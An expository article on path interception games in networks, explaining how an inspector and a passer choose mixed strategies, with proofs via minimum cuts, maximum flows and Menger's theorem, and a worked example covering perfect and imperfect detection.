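# Path interception games: inspecting a network's edges or vertices when detection can fail

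## The game, its players and the concepts it uses

A path interception game has two players and takes place on a network. The passer chooses a path from a start s to a destination t. The interceptor chooses one place to inspect, either an edge (a road, a stretch of river, a data link) or a vertex (a junction where edges meet). Neither knows the other's choice. If the path runs through the inspected place, the interceptor catches the passer with certainty in the simplest version of the game, and with some known probability in a more general version. The theory is about how each player should choose, and how often the interceptor will succeed when both choose well.

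The game on a general network comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with planning and logistics. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) use the inspecting player as a simplified model of US and allied forces trying to stop the smuggling of drugs and precursor chemicals along the river, road and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

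### The rules

The network is a directed graph with a finite set of vertices, including s and t, and a set E of edges, each leading from one vertex to another. A path from s to t follows edges in their direction and visits no vertex twice. *Path coalitional games* (Aziz and Sørensen, 2011) defines the edge version of the game, in which the interceptor picks one edge from E and the passer picks one path from s to t. The interceptor receives 1 if the edge lies on the path and 0 if it does not.

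They call this the Edge Path Noncooperative Game (EPNG). In the companion Vertex Path Noncooperative Game (VPNG), the interceptor picks a vertex instead and receives 1 if the path goes through it. The interceptor cannot pick s or t, because every path contains both and an inspection there could never miss. In *Hitting a Path*, Szeszlér (2018) also rules out an edge directly from s to t in the vertex game, because a passer who took it would avoid every vertex the interceptor can inspect.

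Inspections can fail, and in Washburn and Wood's model each edge e has a known detection probability p, the chance that an interceptor inspecting e catches a passer who crosses it. If the interceptor inspects e, the payoff is p when e lies on the passer's path and 0 otherwise. The 1-or-0 game is the special case of perfect detection, where every p equals 1. In both games, the expected payoff is the probability that the interceptor catches the passer.

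The interceptor tries to maximize the probability of detection and the passer tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. This restricts the game to cases where the passer does not mind a long path, every edge takes the same resources to inspect, and both players know the network and all the detection probabilities.

### A network with three paths

Take a network with four vertices, s, a, b and t, and five edges: s→a, s→b, a→b, a→t and b→t. When detection can fail, the detection probabilities are 0.25 on s→a, 0.25 on s→b, 1 on a→b, 1 on a→t and 0.5 on b→t. For now, let detection be perfect. The passer has three paths, two that go through a single intermediate vertex and one that crosses from a to b on the way. With a row for each edge and a column for each path, the interceptor's payoffs are:

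| Edge inspected | s→a→t | s→b→t | s→a→b→t |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s→b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a→b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a→t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b→t | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player always has a reason to switch. Every row contains a 0, so some path avoids whichever edge the interceptor inspects, and every column contains a 1, so the interceptor can catch the passer on any given path by inspecting the right edge. For example, if the interceptor always inspects s→a, the passer learns this and takes s→b→t. The interceptor then moves to s→b, the passer switches to s→a→t, and the interceptor returns to s→a, which starts the cycle again.

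### Randomising

The players can avoid being predictable by choosing at random. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a probability distribution over pure strategies a mixed strategy. If the interceptor inspects edge e with probability x(e), and the passer independently takes path P with probability y(P), the probability of a catch is the sum of x(e) · M(e, P) · y(P) over all edges and paths, where M(e, P) is the table entry for edge e and path P.

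The payoff a strategy guarantees is its worst-case payoff, which a player can find by checking only the opponent's pure strategies. The payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against the pure strategies in it, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those payoffs.

Spreading probability evenly is not good enough for either player. An interceptor who inspects each of the five edges with probability 1/5 catches a passer on s→a→b→t with probability 3/5, but on either two-edge path with probability only 2/5, so this strategy guarantees only a 2/5 chance of interception. A passer who takes each of the three paths with probability 1/3 uses s→a with probability 2/3, so an interceptor who inspects that edge succeeds with probability 2/3.

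Both can do better. The interceptor can toss a fair coin between s→a and s→b. Each of the three paths uses exactly one of these edges, so the catch probability is 1/2 whatever the passer does. The passer can toss a fair coin between s→a→t and s→b→t. These paths have no edge in common, so no inspection succeeds more than half the time. Neither player can guarantee a better result, because the other's coin toss prevents it.

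That the two guarantees meet is no accident of this network. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many pure strategies:

max over x of (min over y of the expected payoff) = min over y of (max over x of the expected payoff).

The left side is the best guarantee the interceptor can obtain, and the right side is the best the passer can obtain. Their common value is the value of the game, which is 1/2 in the example. With only pure strategies, the left side would be 0 and the right side would be 1. The value is a security level rather than a forecast, so the interceptor may be able to do much better than 1/2 against a passer with a known habit.

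### Why the table fails in large networks

In principle the table is all anyone needs. Finding the best mixed strategy is a linear program, that is, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and standard methods solve such programs efficiently. Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues (2012), in *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing*, write out the pair of programs for the game with one edge and one path. The interceptor looks for probabilities x(e), none negative and adding up to 1, that make a number w as large as possible while satisfying one inequality per path: the probabilities of the edges on that path must add up to at least w. For the example there are three:

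- x(s→a) + x(a→t) ≥ w
- x(s→b) + x(b→t) ≥ w
- x(s→a) + x(a→b) + x(b→t) ≥ w

The passer's program is the dual. It has a probability for every path and an inequality for every edge, and it minimizes the largest probability with which the passer uses any one edge.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Suppose a road splits into two branches, each two edges long, which then rejoin, and this happens thirty times in a row. The network has only 120 edges, but the passer makes thirty independent two-way choices, which gives over a billion paths. Denser networks have far more. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, give about 6.6 × 10^18 paths without cycles for a network of 20 vertices in which an edge joins every pair. That figure matches a count over all possible starts and destinations. For one fixed s and t the number is about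 1.7 × 10^16, which is still far too many to list, though the interceptor has only 190 edges to choose from. Their simplified road map of southern Mumbai is much larger, with about 250 vertices and 600 edges.

The linear program is easy to solve relative to its own size, but that size is exponential in the size of the network. Washburn and Wood showed that network flow methods can find optimal strategies without writing the program out. These methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

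### Cuts and flows

Suppose each edge has a capacity, the most that can pass along it. A flow from s to t assigns each edge an amount between zero and its capacity, such that the total entering each vertex other than s and t equals the total leaving it. The size of the flow is the net amount leaving s.

A cut is a set of edges that contains at least one edge of every path from s to t. The edges leading out of any group of vertices that includes s but not t form a cut, because every path from s to t starts inside the group and ends outside it. The capacity of a cut is the total capacity of its edges.

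The example has four cuts of this kind. The third column below gives their capacities when every edge has capacity 1, and the fourth gives them when s→a and b→t have capacity 2 instead.

| Vertices on the side of s | Edges in the cut | Capacity, all edges 1 | Capacity, s→a and b→t raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s→a, s→b | 2 | 3 |
| s, a | s→b, a→b, a→t | 3 | 3 |
| s, b | s→a, b→t | 2 | 4 |
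| s, a, b | a→t, b→t | 2 | 3 |

No flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut, because all of it has to cross. The max-flow min-cut theorem of Ford and Fulkerson adds that some flow is exactly as large as the smallest cut. With all capacities at 1, the minimum cut is 2, and sending one unit along s→a→t and another along s→b→t gives a flow of that size, leaving a→b empty. With the two larger capacities, the minimum rises to 3, and one unit along each of the three paths fills every edge. The cut formed by s→a and b→t then has capacity 4, more than the flow, because the unit on s→a→b→t crosses it twice and comes back along a→b in between.

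When all capacities are 1, the maximum flow equals the largest number of paths from s to t that share no edge, a result known as Menger's theorem. Calinescu and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds the paths and a minimum cut in time at most proportional to the square of the number of edges.

A mixed strategy for the passer can be written as a flow. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2016), in *Optimal players policies for discrete and continuous ambush games*, start by recording a probability for each edge instead of each path. They require the probability of arriving at a vertex to equal the probability of leaving it, which gives a flow of size 1. Conversely, any such flow breaks up into paths with probabilities adding up to 1, plus perhaps some closed loops, which the passer can drop. Szeszlér uses this fact in his proofs. The edge probabilities are enough to analyse the game because the chance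 that an inspection of edge e succeeds depends only on how often the passer uses e and on the detection probability there. The passer therefore needs to spread a unit of flow so that no edge is too dangerous, and this problem has one unknown per edge instead of one per path.

An edge with detection probability p has capacity 1/p, which equals 1 when detection is perfect. This capacity is used only for calculation and doesn't depend on how much traffic the real road could carry. The minimum cut for these capacities gives both the value of the game and an optimal strategy for the interceptor.

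### Origins and names

The game developed from more than one earlier game. Boidot and colleagues trace ambush games back to Rufus Isaacs's duel between a battleship and a bomber, which William Ruckle extended to two dimensions. In *Ambushing Random Walks I* (Ruckle, Fennell and colleagues, 1976), a player named Blue tries to cross a rectangular lattice on which another player, Red, has placed obstacles. *Ambushing Random Walks III* (Ruckle and Reay, 1981) replaced the lattice with a continuous rectangle and allowed other payoffs, such as one that depends on how far Blue gets before meeting an ambush. Joseph and Feron later gave each node of a network its own payoff, and other researchers applied their formulation to piracy and to the transport of cash. Jain and colleagues distinguish ambush games from related games by who moves. Only the patroller moves in a search game, both players move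 in an infiltration game, and only the evader moves in an ambush game.

Washburn and Wood studied the inspection of an edge in arbitrary networks. Aziz and Sørensen came to the problem from cooperative game theory, where they were studying how to share a reward among edges or vertices that jointly connect s to t. They named the players the interceptor and the passer, called the whole family path intercept games, and noted that their EPNG is equivalent to Washburn and Wood's game. They knew of no earlier treatment of the vertex version in the interdiction literature. They may well be right, although Ruckle had placed obstacles on a lattice decades earlier.

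Later authors disagree even on the order of play. *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (2015) presents Washburn and Wood's game as sequential, with the path chosen first and the inspection second. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, call it simultaneous. In *Continuous Network Interdiction*, Washburn (2006) in effect does the same, citing the 1995 paper for the case where neither side knows the other's action. The simultaneous reading must be right, because an interceptor who saw the actual path before inspecting would always win under perfect detection. A player could, however, safely announce an optimal mixed strategy in advance, as long as the outcome of the draw stayed secret, because the strategy's guarantee already allows for the opponent's best reply.

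The players' names vary even more, and "defender" can refer to either player. Szeszlér's Defender chooses the path, running a connection through a network under attack, while the defender in Jain and colleagues' game is a police force that inspects by setting up checkpoints. The names "interceptor" and "passer" don't imply which player is in the right.

| Work | Who inspects | Who chooses the path |
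|---|---|---|
| Ruckle and colleagues | red | blue |
| Washburn and Wood | interdictor | evader |
| Aziz and Sørensen | interceptor | passer |
| Jain and colleagues | defender | attacker |
| Calinescu and colleagues | attacker | designer |
| *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions*, on Washburn and Wood's game | interdictor | defender |
| Boidot and colleagues | ambusher, or RED | traveler, or BLUE |
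| Szeszlér | Attacker | Defender |
| Dahan and colleagues, in their own game | interdictor | routing entity |

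## Inspecting edges with perfect detection

When inspections never fail, the value of the game is 1/c, where c is the number of edges in a smallest cut. If c is 3, the interceptor catches the passer one time in three, however many edges the network has. Calinescu and colleagues state the value as 1 divided by the maximum flow and credit the result to Washburn and Wood, among others.

### Why the value is 1/c

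The proof gives each player a strategy and checks what it guarantees.

The interceptor finds a smallest cut C and inspects each of its c edges with probability 1/c. Take any path P from s to t.

- P contains at least one edge of C, because C is a cut.
- The interceptor catches a passer on P with probability k/c, where k is the number of edges of C on P.
- Since k is at least 1, this probability is at least 1/c.

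The passer finds c paths from s to t, no two of which share an edge, and takes each with probability 1/c.

- At most one of the c paths contains e, because no two of them share an edge.
- The passer therefore crosses e with probability 1/c or 0.
- An interceptor who inspects e succeeds with probability at most 1/c.

The value is at least 1/c by the first check and at most 1/c by the second, so it equals 1/c. The only step that needs more argument is the existence of the c paths, which Menger's theorem guarantees. There cannot be more than c of them, because each must contain an edge of C that no other path contains.

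### Menger's theorem

In 1927, Karl Menger published his theorem for paths that share no vertex. The course notes *Menger's theorem, flows, and circulations* derive the edge version from it. They also describe an algorithm of Ford and Fulkerson that proves the edge version directly and finds the paths.

After finding k edge-disjoint paths, the passer builds an auxiliary network on the same vertices, keeping every edge the paths don't use and reversing every edge they do. Following a reversed edge means removing that edge from the path that used it. The passer then searches the auxiliary network for a route from s to t.

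If there is a route, the passer can add to the collection the edges the route follows forwards and delete those it crosses backwards. In the new collection, the same number of edges enter and leave each vertex other than s and t, and the net number leaving s is one higher than before. The new collection therefore splits into k + 1 edge-disjoint paths and possibly some closed loops, which the passer can discard.

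If there is no route, let U be the set of vertices that the search can reach from s. Every original edge leading out of U is in use, since otherwise the search could have followed it. No edge leading into U is in use, since the search could then have followed its reversal. The k paths therefore leave U once each and never return, so exactly k edges lead out of U, and these edges form a cut. Every cut has at least k edges, because each of the k edge-disjoint paths must use a different edge of it, so k = c.

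Each round is one search through the edges, and the number of successful rounds, c, is at most the number of edges. The running time is therefore quadratic, as stated earlier.

The example network shows why the reversed edges are necessary. Suppose the passer makes a poor first choice, s→a→b→t. The unused edges s→b and a→t don't meet, so they can't form a second path. In the auxiliary network, the reversed edge b→a joins them into the route s→b→a→t. Adding s→b and a→t and deleting a→b leaves two disjoint paths, s→a→t and s→b→t. The next search cannot leave s because both edges out of it are in use. So U contains only s, the cut is {s→a, s→b}, c is 2 and the value is 1/2.

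### The two linear programs

The same result follows from the players' linear programs. Here x(P) is the sum of the inspection probabilities x(e) along a path P, and y(e) is the sum of the probabilities y(P) of all paths through an edge e.

| | Interceptor | Passer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise w | minimise λ |
| Main constraints | x(P) ≥ w for every path P | y(e) ≤ λ for every edge e |
| Probabilities | all x(e) ≥ 0, with sum 1 | all y(P) ≥ 0, with sum 1 |

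To see that these programs are duals, look for an upper bound on w. Choose any multipliers y(P) ≥ 0, one for each path, and any number λ. For every x and w that satisfy the interceptor's constraints,

w ≤ w + Σ y(P) · (x(P) − w) + λ · (1 − Σ x(e)),

where the first sum runs over paths and the second over edges. The terms in the first sum are never negative, and the last bracket is zero. Collecting the terms in w and in each x(e) turns the right-hand side into

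λ + w · (1 − Σ y(P)) + Σ x(e) · (y(e) − λ).

This must give the bound λ for every w and every non-negative x(e). It does exactly when the multipliers add up to 1 and y(e) ≤ λ for every edge. These conditions are the passer's constraints. The best such bound is the smallest λ, so the passer's objective is to minimize λ.

In general, proving that the largest w equals the smallest λ requires the duality theorem of linear programming. Here the smallest cut gives a solution with w = 1/c and the disjoint paths give one with λ = 1/c, so the equality follows without the theorem.

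Rescaling turns both programs into standard network problems. *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2015) studies a problem about dividing a reward whose linear program is the interceptor's in different notation. In effect, it sets z(e) = x(e)/w. Every path then has a z-total of at least 1, and the sum of all the z(e) is 1/w, so maximising w means minimising that sum. This is the minimum-cut problem, except that z may select fractions of edges. If the passer likewise sets f(P) = y(P)/λ, the amounts f(P) form a flow of total size 1/λ, with at most one unit on each edge. Minimising λ therefore means maximising the flow.

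### Checking every path with one calculation

A proposed x satisfies all the path inequalities if it satisfies the one for the path with the smallest total. With x(e) as the length of edge e, that path is a shortest path from s to t, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds without listing the others. If its length is at least w, every path inequality holds; otherwise, that path violates one.

If the interceptor inspects each of the example's five edges with probability 1/5, the shortest paths have length 2/5. A claim that this schedule guarantees w = 1/2 therefore fails on s→a→t. Because the length of the shortest path is exactly what a schedule guarantees, anyone can check an inspection schedule by computing that length, without knowing how the schedule was produced.

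Aziz and Sørensen use the test inside the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs that tries a sequence of candidate solutions. The method does not require the full list of inequalities, only a way to confirm that a candidate satisfies all of them or find one that fails. The number of candidates grows polynomially with the size of the network. A minimum-cut calculation is simpler for the plain game, but Aziz and Sørensen need the ellipsoid method for a version of the reward-sharing problem in which using an edge costs money.

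The interceptor's program can also include the shortest-path calculation. Each vertex v has a variable d(v), with d(s) = 0 and d(v) ≤ d(u) + x(u→v) for every edge u→v. For a fixed x, the largest possible d(t) is the length of the shortest path, so the interceptor can maximise d(t). In the earlier network of thirty successive splits, 120 edge inequalities replace more than a billion path inequalities. The edge flows described earlier shrink the passer's program similarly. The lecture notes *Maximum Flow and Minimum Cut* set out the path and edge forms and leave the proof that they are equivalent as an exercise.

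### All the optimal inspection strategies

A network can have several smallest cuts, and inspecting the edges of any one of them uniformly at random is optimal. The interceptor can also draw one of these cuts at random, with any probabilities, and then inspect a uniformly random edge of it. These are the only optimal strategies. Aziz and Sørensen stated this without a full proof, and Fang and colleagues derived it from the known solutions of the minimum-cut program. In *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) quote the corresponding theorem of Reijnierse and colleagues for flow games, in which the owners of edges share the proceeds of a maximum flow.

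A short proof uses a technique from Ngo's *Randomized Algorithms*, which is to cut the network at a random distance from s. Let x be any optimal inspection strategy and let z(e) = c · x(e). The values z(e) add up to c, and because x guarantees 1/c, every path from s to t has z-length at least 1. Let d(v) be the z-distance from s to v. Draw r uniformly between 0 and 1, and let C(r) be the set of edges that lead from a vertex with d ≤ r to a vertex with d > r.

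1. C(r) is a cut, because s has distance 0 and t has distance at least 1. It therefore contains at least c edges.
2. An edge u→v belongs to C(r) only if d(u) ≤ r < d(v). Since d(v) is at most d(u) + z(u→v), this happens with probability at most z(u→v).
3. The expected number of edges in C(r) is therefore at most the sum of the z(e), which is c.

C(r) never has fewer than c edges and has at most c on average, so it is a smallest cut for every r. Ngo uses this to find a smallest cut. The same argument also shows that the inequality in step 2 is an equality for every edge, so each z(e) is exactly the probability that e belongs to C(r). Dividing by c shows that x is the strategy of drawing r, taking the smallest cut C(r) and inspecting one of its edges uniformly at random.

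In the example, suppose the interceptor inspects s→a with probability 0.35, s→b with 0.2, a→t with 0.15 and b→t with 0.3. The two short paths have total 0.5 and the long one 0.65, so the strategy is optimal. Doubling the probabilities gives distances of 0.4 to b, 0.7 to a and 1 to t. The random cut is then:

| Range of r | Vertices within distance r | Smallest cut | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
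| 0 to 0.4 | s | s→a, s→b | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | s, b | s→a, b→t | 0.3 |
| 0.7 to 1 | s, a, b | a→t, b→t | 0.3 |

These are the only smallest cuts in the network, and none of them contains a→b. The path inequalities show why that edge is never worth inspecting. The paths s→a→t and s→b→t share no edge, and both avoid a→b. If the interceptor inspects a→b with probability δ > 0, only 1 − δ remains for the edges of those two paths, so at least one path gets a total of at most (1 − δ)/2.

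With a→b ruled out, the inspection probabilities on each of the two short paths must sum to exactly 1/2. The strategy is then determined by p, the probability of inspecting s→a, and q, the probability of inspecting s→b, since a→t gets 1/2 − p and b→t gets 1/2 − q. The long path uses s→a and b→t, so p + 1/2 − q must be at least 1/2, which means q ≤ p. The optimal strategies therefore form a triangle, 0 ≤ q ≤ p ≤ 1/2, with one corner for each smallest cut. The condition q ≤ p excludes a fourth corner, the pair {s→b, a→t}, which is not a cut because the path s→a→b→t avoids both edges.

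The passer has no such freedom here. An interceptor who inspects s→a or b→t with equal probability always catches a passer on s→a→b→t, so no optimal strategy for the passer uses that path. The passer's only optimal strategy is to take each of the two short paths with probability 1/2. In any network, every path used in an optimal strategy for the passer crosses each smallest cut exactly once. If one of the paths crossed such a cut more than once, an interceptor who inspected the cut's edges uniformly at random would catch the passer with probability above 1/c.

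Even a small network can have many smallest cuts. Twenty separate routes from s to t, each two edges long, have 40 edges in total but 2^20 smallest cuts, over a million, because a smallest cut can use either edge of each route. The interceptor needs only one smallest cut, but a later section discusses reasons to prefer some optimal strategies to others.

### Two-way edges

An inspection of a two-way road covers travel in both directions. The value is still 1/c, but c and the list of smallest cuts can change.

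If every edge of the example is undirected, the passer gains a fourth path, s–b–a–t, which avoids both s–a and b–t. The pair {s–a, b–t} is therefore no longer a cut. Separating s and b from a and t now takes three edges, because the cut must also include a–b. The other two smallest cuts are still cuts, so the value stays at 1/2. The new path adds the constraint q + 1/2 − p ≥ 1/2, which together with q ≤ p forces p = q and reduces the triangle of optimal strategies to one of its sides.

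In other networks the value itself changes. Reversing b→t in the directed example forces every path to end with a→t, so inspecting that edge always catches the passer. With two-way edges the value is again 1/2. The procedure of Calinescu and colleagues has the passer construct an undirected graph before looking for disjoint paths. In this example it could return s–b–t, which one-way edges forbid, so the procedure is safe only if the passer may use edges in both directions.

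Szeszlér derives the undirected result from the directed one by replacing each undirected edge between u and v with two directed edges, u→v and v→u. If an undirected edge crosses the boundary of a group of vertices that contains s but not t, exactly one edge of its directed pair leads out of the group. The smallest cuts therefore have the same size in both networks, and the directed game has value 1/c. Adding the two probabilities in each pair converts an optimal interceptor strategy for the directed game into one for the undirected game. The converted strategy does at least as well because one inspection now covers both directions.

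An optimal strategy for the passer in the directed game isn't always optimal on the undirected network. In the example, suppose the passer takes s→a→b→t and s→b→a→t with probability 1/2 each. The passer then uses each directed edge with probability at most 1/2, so this strategy is optimal in the directed game. On the undirected network, however, both paths use the edge a–b, so an interceptor who inspects it always succeeds.

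Szeszlér repairs such strategies by rerouting. Suppose one path uses u→v and another uses v→u, and the first is no more likely than the second. One new route follows the first path from s to u and then the second from u to t. The other follows the second path from s to v and then the first from v to t. If a new route visits a vertex twice, Szeszlér cuts out the loop. He then subtracts the first path's probability from each old path and adds the same amount to each new one. No directed edge becomes more likely to be used, and u→v and v→u both become less likely. Repeating the exchange leaves a strategy that uses each undirected edge in at most one direction, so the bound of 1/c for directed edges also holds for undirected ones. In the example, one exchange gives the even split between s→a→t and s→b→t again.

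The rerouting is easier to do on edge flows. If the passer uses u→v with probability 0.3 and v→u with probability 0.2, subtracting 0.2 from both leaves the balance at every vertex unchanged. Doing this once for each edge removes every conflict.

In the network of 20 vertices with an edge between every pair, a group of k vertices has k(20 − k) edges to the rest. This number is smallest when the group has 1 or 19 vertices, which gives 19 edges. The value is therefore 1/19, and the interceptor can guarantee it by choosing at random among the 19 edges at s. Choosing at random among all 190 edges would guarantee only 1/190, because the passer could take the direct edge from s to t.

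## Inspecting edges with imperfect detection

When inspections can fail, the number of edges in a smallest cut no longer determines the value. In the example network, the actual detection probabilities are 0.25 on s→a and s→b, 1 on a→b and a→t, and 0.5 on b→t. The coin toss between s→a and s→b, which guaranteed 1/2 with perfect detection, now guarantees only 1/8, because the interceptor still chooses the right edge half the time but then detects the passer only one time in four.

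An edge with imperfect detection can be replaced by parallel edges with perfect detection. For example, b→t becomes two parallel edges, and an inspection covers one of them and never fails there. If either player picks one of the two at random, the inspection succeeds with probability 0.5, whichever one the other player picks. The pair is therefore equivalent to the original edge. By the same reasoning, s→a and s→b each become four parallel edges, while a→b and a→t remain single edges.

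If each lane is treated as a separate edge, detection is perfect again, and the value is 1 divided by the number of lanes in a smallest cut. That cut has three lanes, one from a→t and two from b→t, so the value is 1/3. The interceptor inspects each of these lanes with probability 1/3, so it inspects a→t with probability 1/3 and b→t with probability 2/3.

An edge with detection probability p has capacity 1/p, which need not be a whole number because the theory of cuts and flows works for any capacities.

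### Why the value is 1/K

Write p(e) for the detection probability of edge e, give e the capacity 1/p(e), and let K be the capacity of a minimum cut. The solution has three parts:

- The value of the game is 1/K.
- The interceptor plays optimally by inspecting each edge e of a minimum cut with probability x(e) = (1/p(e))/K.
- The passer plays optimally by splitting a maximum flow into paths and taking each path with probability equal to its share of the flow.

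*Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Nehme, 2009), a dissertation on placing radiation detectors to catch nuclear smugglers, restates Washburn and Wood's inspection rule. The inspector chooses each edge of the minimum cut with probability inversely proportional to the detection probability on that edge.

To check the interceptor's guarantee, let C be the minimum cut. The probabilities x(e) add up to 1 because the capacities of the edges in C add up to K. If a path P uses an edge e of C, the chance that the interceptor catches the passer there is

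x(e) · p(e) = (1/p(e))/K · p(e) = 1/K.

The detection probability cancels, so the passer is equally likely to be caught on any edge of the cut. P uses at least one edge of C, so the interceptor catches the passer with probability at least 1/K.

For the passer, the max-flow min-cut theorem supplies a flow of size K that puts an amount f(e) of at most 1/p(e) on each edge. Without its loops, this flow splits into paths carrying amounts f(P) that add up to K. If the passer takes path P with probability f(P)/K, the probability of crossing e is at most f(e)/K. An inspection of e therefore succeeds with probability at most

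p(e) · f(e)/K ≤ 1/K.

The two guarantees are equal, so the value of the game is 1/K. Szeszlér uses much the same argument to prove a more general theorem that also allows for inspection costs. He scales the capacities so that the maximum flow is 1, and the passer then chooses each path with probability equal to the flow along it.

The reciprocals also follow from the interceptor's linear program. The path inequalities now sum p(e) · x(e) instead of x(e), so the earlier rescaling becomes z(e) = p(e) · x(e)/w. The interceptor then minimises the sum of (1/p(e)) · z(e) over all edges, which is the minimum-cut problem with capacities 1/p(e). In *Conflito em Redes*, Machado and Sinotti (2004) use a substitution of this kind to explain Washburn and Wood's method. They compare the effect to congestion, since edges with a high detection probability have low capacity and fill up quickly, so the passer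 has to send the rest of the flow elsewhere.

Let c be the number of edges in a smallest cut. If every edge has the same detection probability p, then K = c/p and the value is p/c. Otherwise, the value lies between the smallest detection probability divided by c and the largest divided by c. In the example, these bounds are 1/8 and 1/2.

The earlier argument about cutting the network at a random distance from s also works here, with the length of edge e set to K · p(e) · x(e) and cuts measured by capacity instead of number of edges. Every optimal inspection strategy is therefore a mixture of strategies of the form above, one for each minimum cut, so the optimal strategy is unique when there is only one minimum cut.

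### Computing both strategies

The following procedure finds an optimal strategy for each player.

1. Look for a path from s to t on which every edge has detection probability 0. If there is one, the passer takes it and the value is 0.
2. Otherwise, give each edge with p(e) > 0 the capacity 1/p(e), and give each edge with p(e) = 0 infinite capacity.
3. Compute a maximum flow from s to t. Its size is K.
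4. Search the network from s, following an edge forwards if it has spare capacity and backwards if it carries flow. The edges that lead from vertices the search reaches to vertices it does not reach form a minimum cut.
5. For the interceptor, draw an edge e from this cut with probability (1/p(e))/K.
6. For the passer, cancel any loops in the flow and trace a path from s to t along edges that still carry flow. Record the smallest amount on any edge of the path, subtract it from all of them, and repeat until no flow remains. Draw one of the recorded paths with probability equal to its amount divided by K.

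Most of the computation goes into finding the maximum flow. Each round of the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm added one whole path when detection was perfect, but with unequal capacities a round may add only a small amount of flow, and a poor choice of routes can make the algorithm very slow. Choosing a route with the fewest edges in every round avoids this. The running time then grows at most in proportion to the number of vertices times the square of the number of edges. Faster algorithms reduce this bound to the number of vertices times the number of edges.

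Step 6 is no slower than that. Each subtraction empties at least one edge, so the passer ends up with no more paths than the network has edges.

The method is also strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the network and not on how many digits the detection probabilities have. Szeszlér proves this for the version with inspection costs, where the algorithm he describes may need as many maximum-flow computations as there are edges, whereas the version without costs needs only one.

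The passer can also skip the list of paths and choose the route along the way. Calinescu and colleagues describe this method for data packets. At each vertex, the packet leaves along edge e with probability f(e) divided by the total flow out of that vertex. The flow must have no loops, or the packet might go round in circles. Each edge is then as likely to be used as if the passer had drawn a whole path at the start, so the guarantee is the same.

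Edges with detection probability 0 have infinite capacity, which software may not accept. Machado and Sinotti use a "sufficiently large" number instead. Any number larger than the sum of the finite capacities is safe, because once step 1 has ruled out an undetectable path, a minimum cut cannot contain an edge with that capacity.

Suppose, for example, that inspections of a→t never work. The finite capacities are 4, 4, 1 and 2, which sum to 11, so any larger number can stand in for the infinite capacity of a→t. The minimum cut is {s→a, b→t}, with capacity 6. The interceptor inspects s→a with probability 2/3 and b→t with probability 1/3, which guarantees a detection probability of at least 1/6. If the planner enters 3 for a→t instead, the algorithm returns {a→t, b→t} with an apparent capacity of 5. The interceptor would then inspect a→t with probability 3/5, although those inspections always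 fail, and a passer on s→a→t would always escape.

### The solution of the example

With the original detection probabilities, the capacities are 4 on s→a and s→b, 1 on a→b and a→t, and 2 on b→t. For each cut, the third column of the table gives the catch probability that the interceptor guarantees by inspecting edges in proportion to their capacity, and the last column gives the probability guaranteed by inspecting every edge of the cut equally often.

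| Edges in the cut | Capacity | Inspecting in proportion to 1/p | Inspecting equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a, s→b | 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| s→b, a→b, a→t | 6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| s→a, b→t | 6 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| a→t, b→t | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The only minimum cut is {a→t, b→t}, so K = 3 and the value is 1/3. The interceptor's only optimal strategy is therefore to inspect a→t with probability 1/3 and b→t with probability 2/3. The catch probability is 1/3 · 1 = 1/3 on s→a→t and 2/3 · 0.5 = 1/3 on each of the other two paths.

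One maximum flow sends 1 unit along s→a→t and 2 units along s→b→t, so one optimal strategy for the passer is to take s→a→t with probability 1/3 and s→b→t with probability 2/3. Another maximum flow sends 1 unit along each of the three paths, s→a→t, s→b→t and s→a→b→t, so taking each path with probability 1/3 is also optimal. The next table shows how often each strategy uses each edge and how often an inspection there succeeds.

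| Edge inspected | p | Use, two paths | Catch, two paths | Use, three paths | Catch, three paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| s→b | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| a→b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a→t | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b→t | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

No inspection succeeds more than a third of the time against either strategy, or against any mixture of the two. The passer can therefore take s→a→b→t with any probability from 0 to 1/3, as long as s→a→t has probability 1/3 and s→b→t has the rest. If the probability of s→a→b→t were higher, inspecting a→b would succeed more than a third of the time, because it always catches a passer who crosses that edge.

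With perfect detection, the passer had to avoid s→a→b→t because it crosses the cut {s→a, b→t} twice. That cut now has capacity 6, so crossing it twice no longer matters. The passer's old strategy, a coin toss between the two short paths, is now a mistake because an interceptor who always inspects a→t would catch the passer half the time.

### Why weak edges on the cut get more inspections

The interceptor does best by inspecting b→t more often than a→t, even though detection is less reliable there, because the passer would otherwise favor the path through b. If the interceptor divides inspections equally between the two edges, the catch probability is 1/2 on s→a→t but only 1/4 on s→b→t, so the passer takes s→b→t. Moving inspections from a→t to b→t raises the smaller probability until the two are equal, which happens when b→t gets twice as many inspections as a→t. If the interceptor always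 inspects a→t, where detection is certain, the passer can take s→b→t and never be caught.

The rule applies only within the chosen cut. The optimal strategy never inspects s→a or s→b, the two weakest edges in the network. Weak detection makes a cut less effective, so the interceptor looks for a cut with few edges and good detection, then spends most of the effort on its weaker edges.

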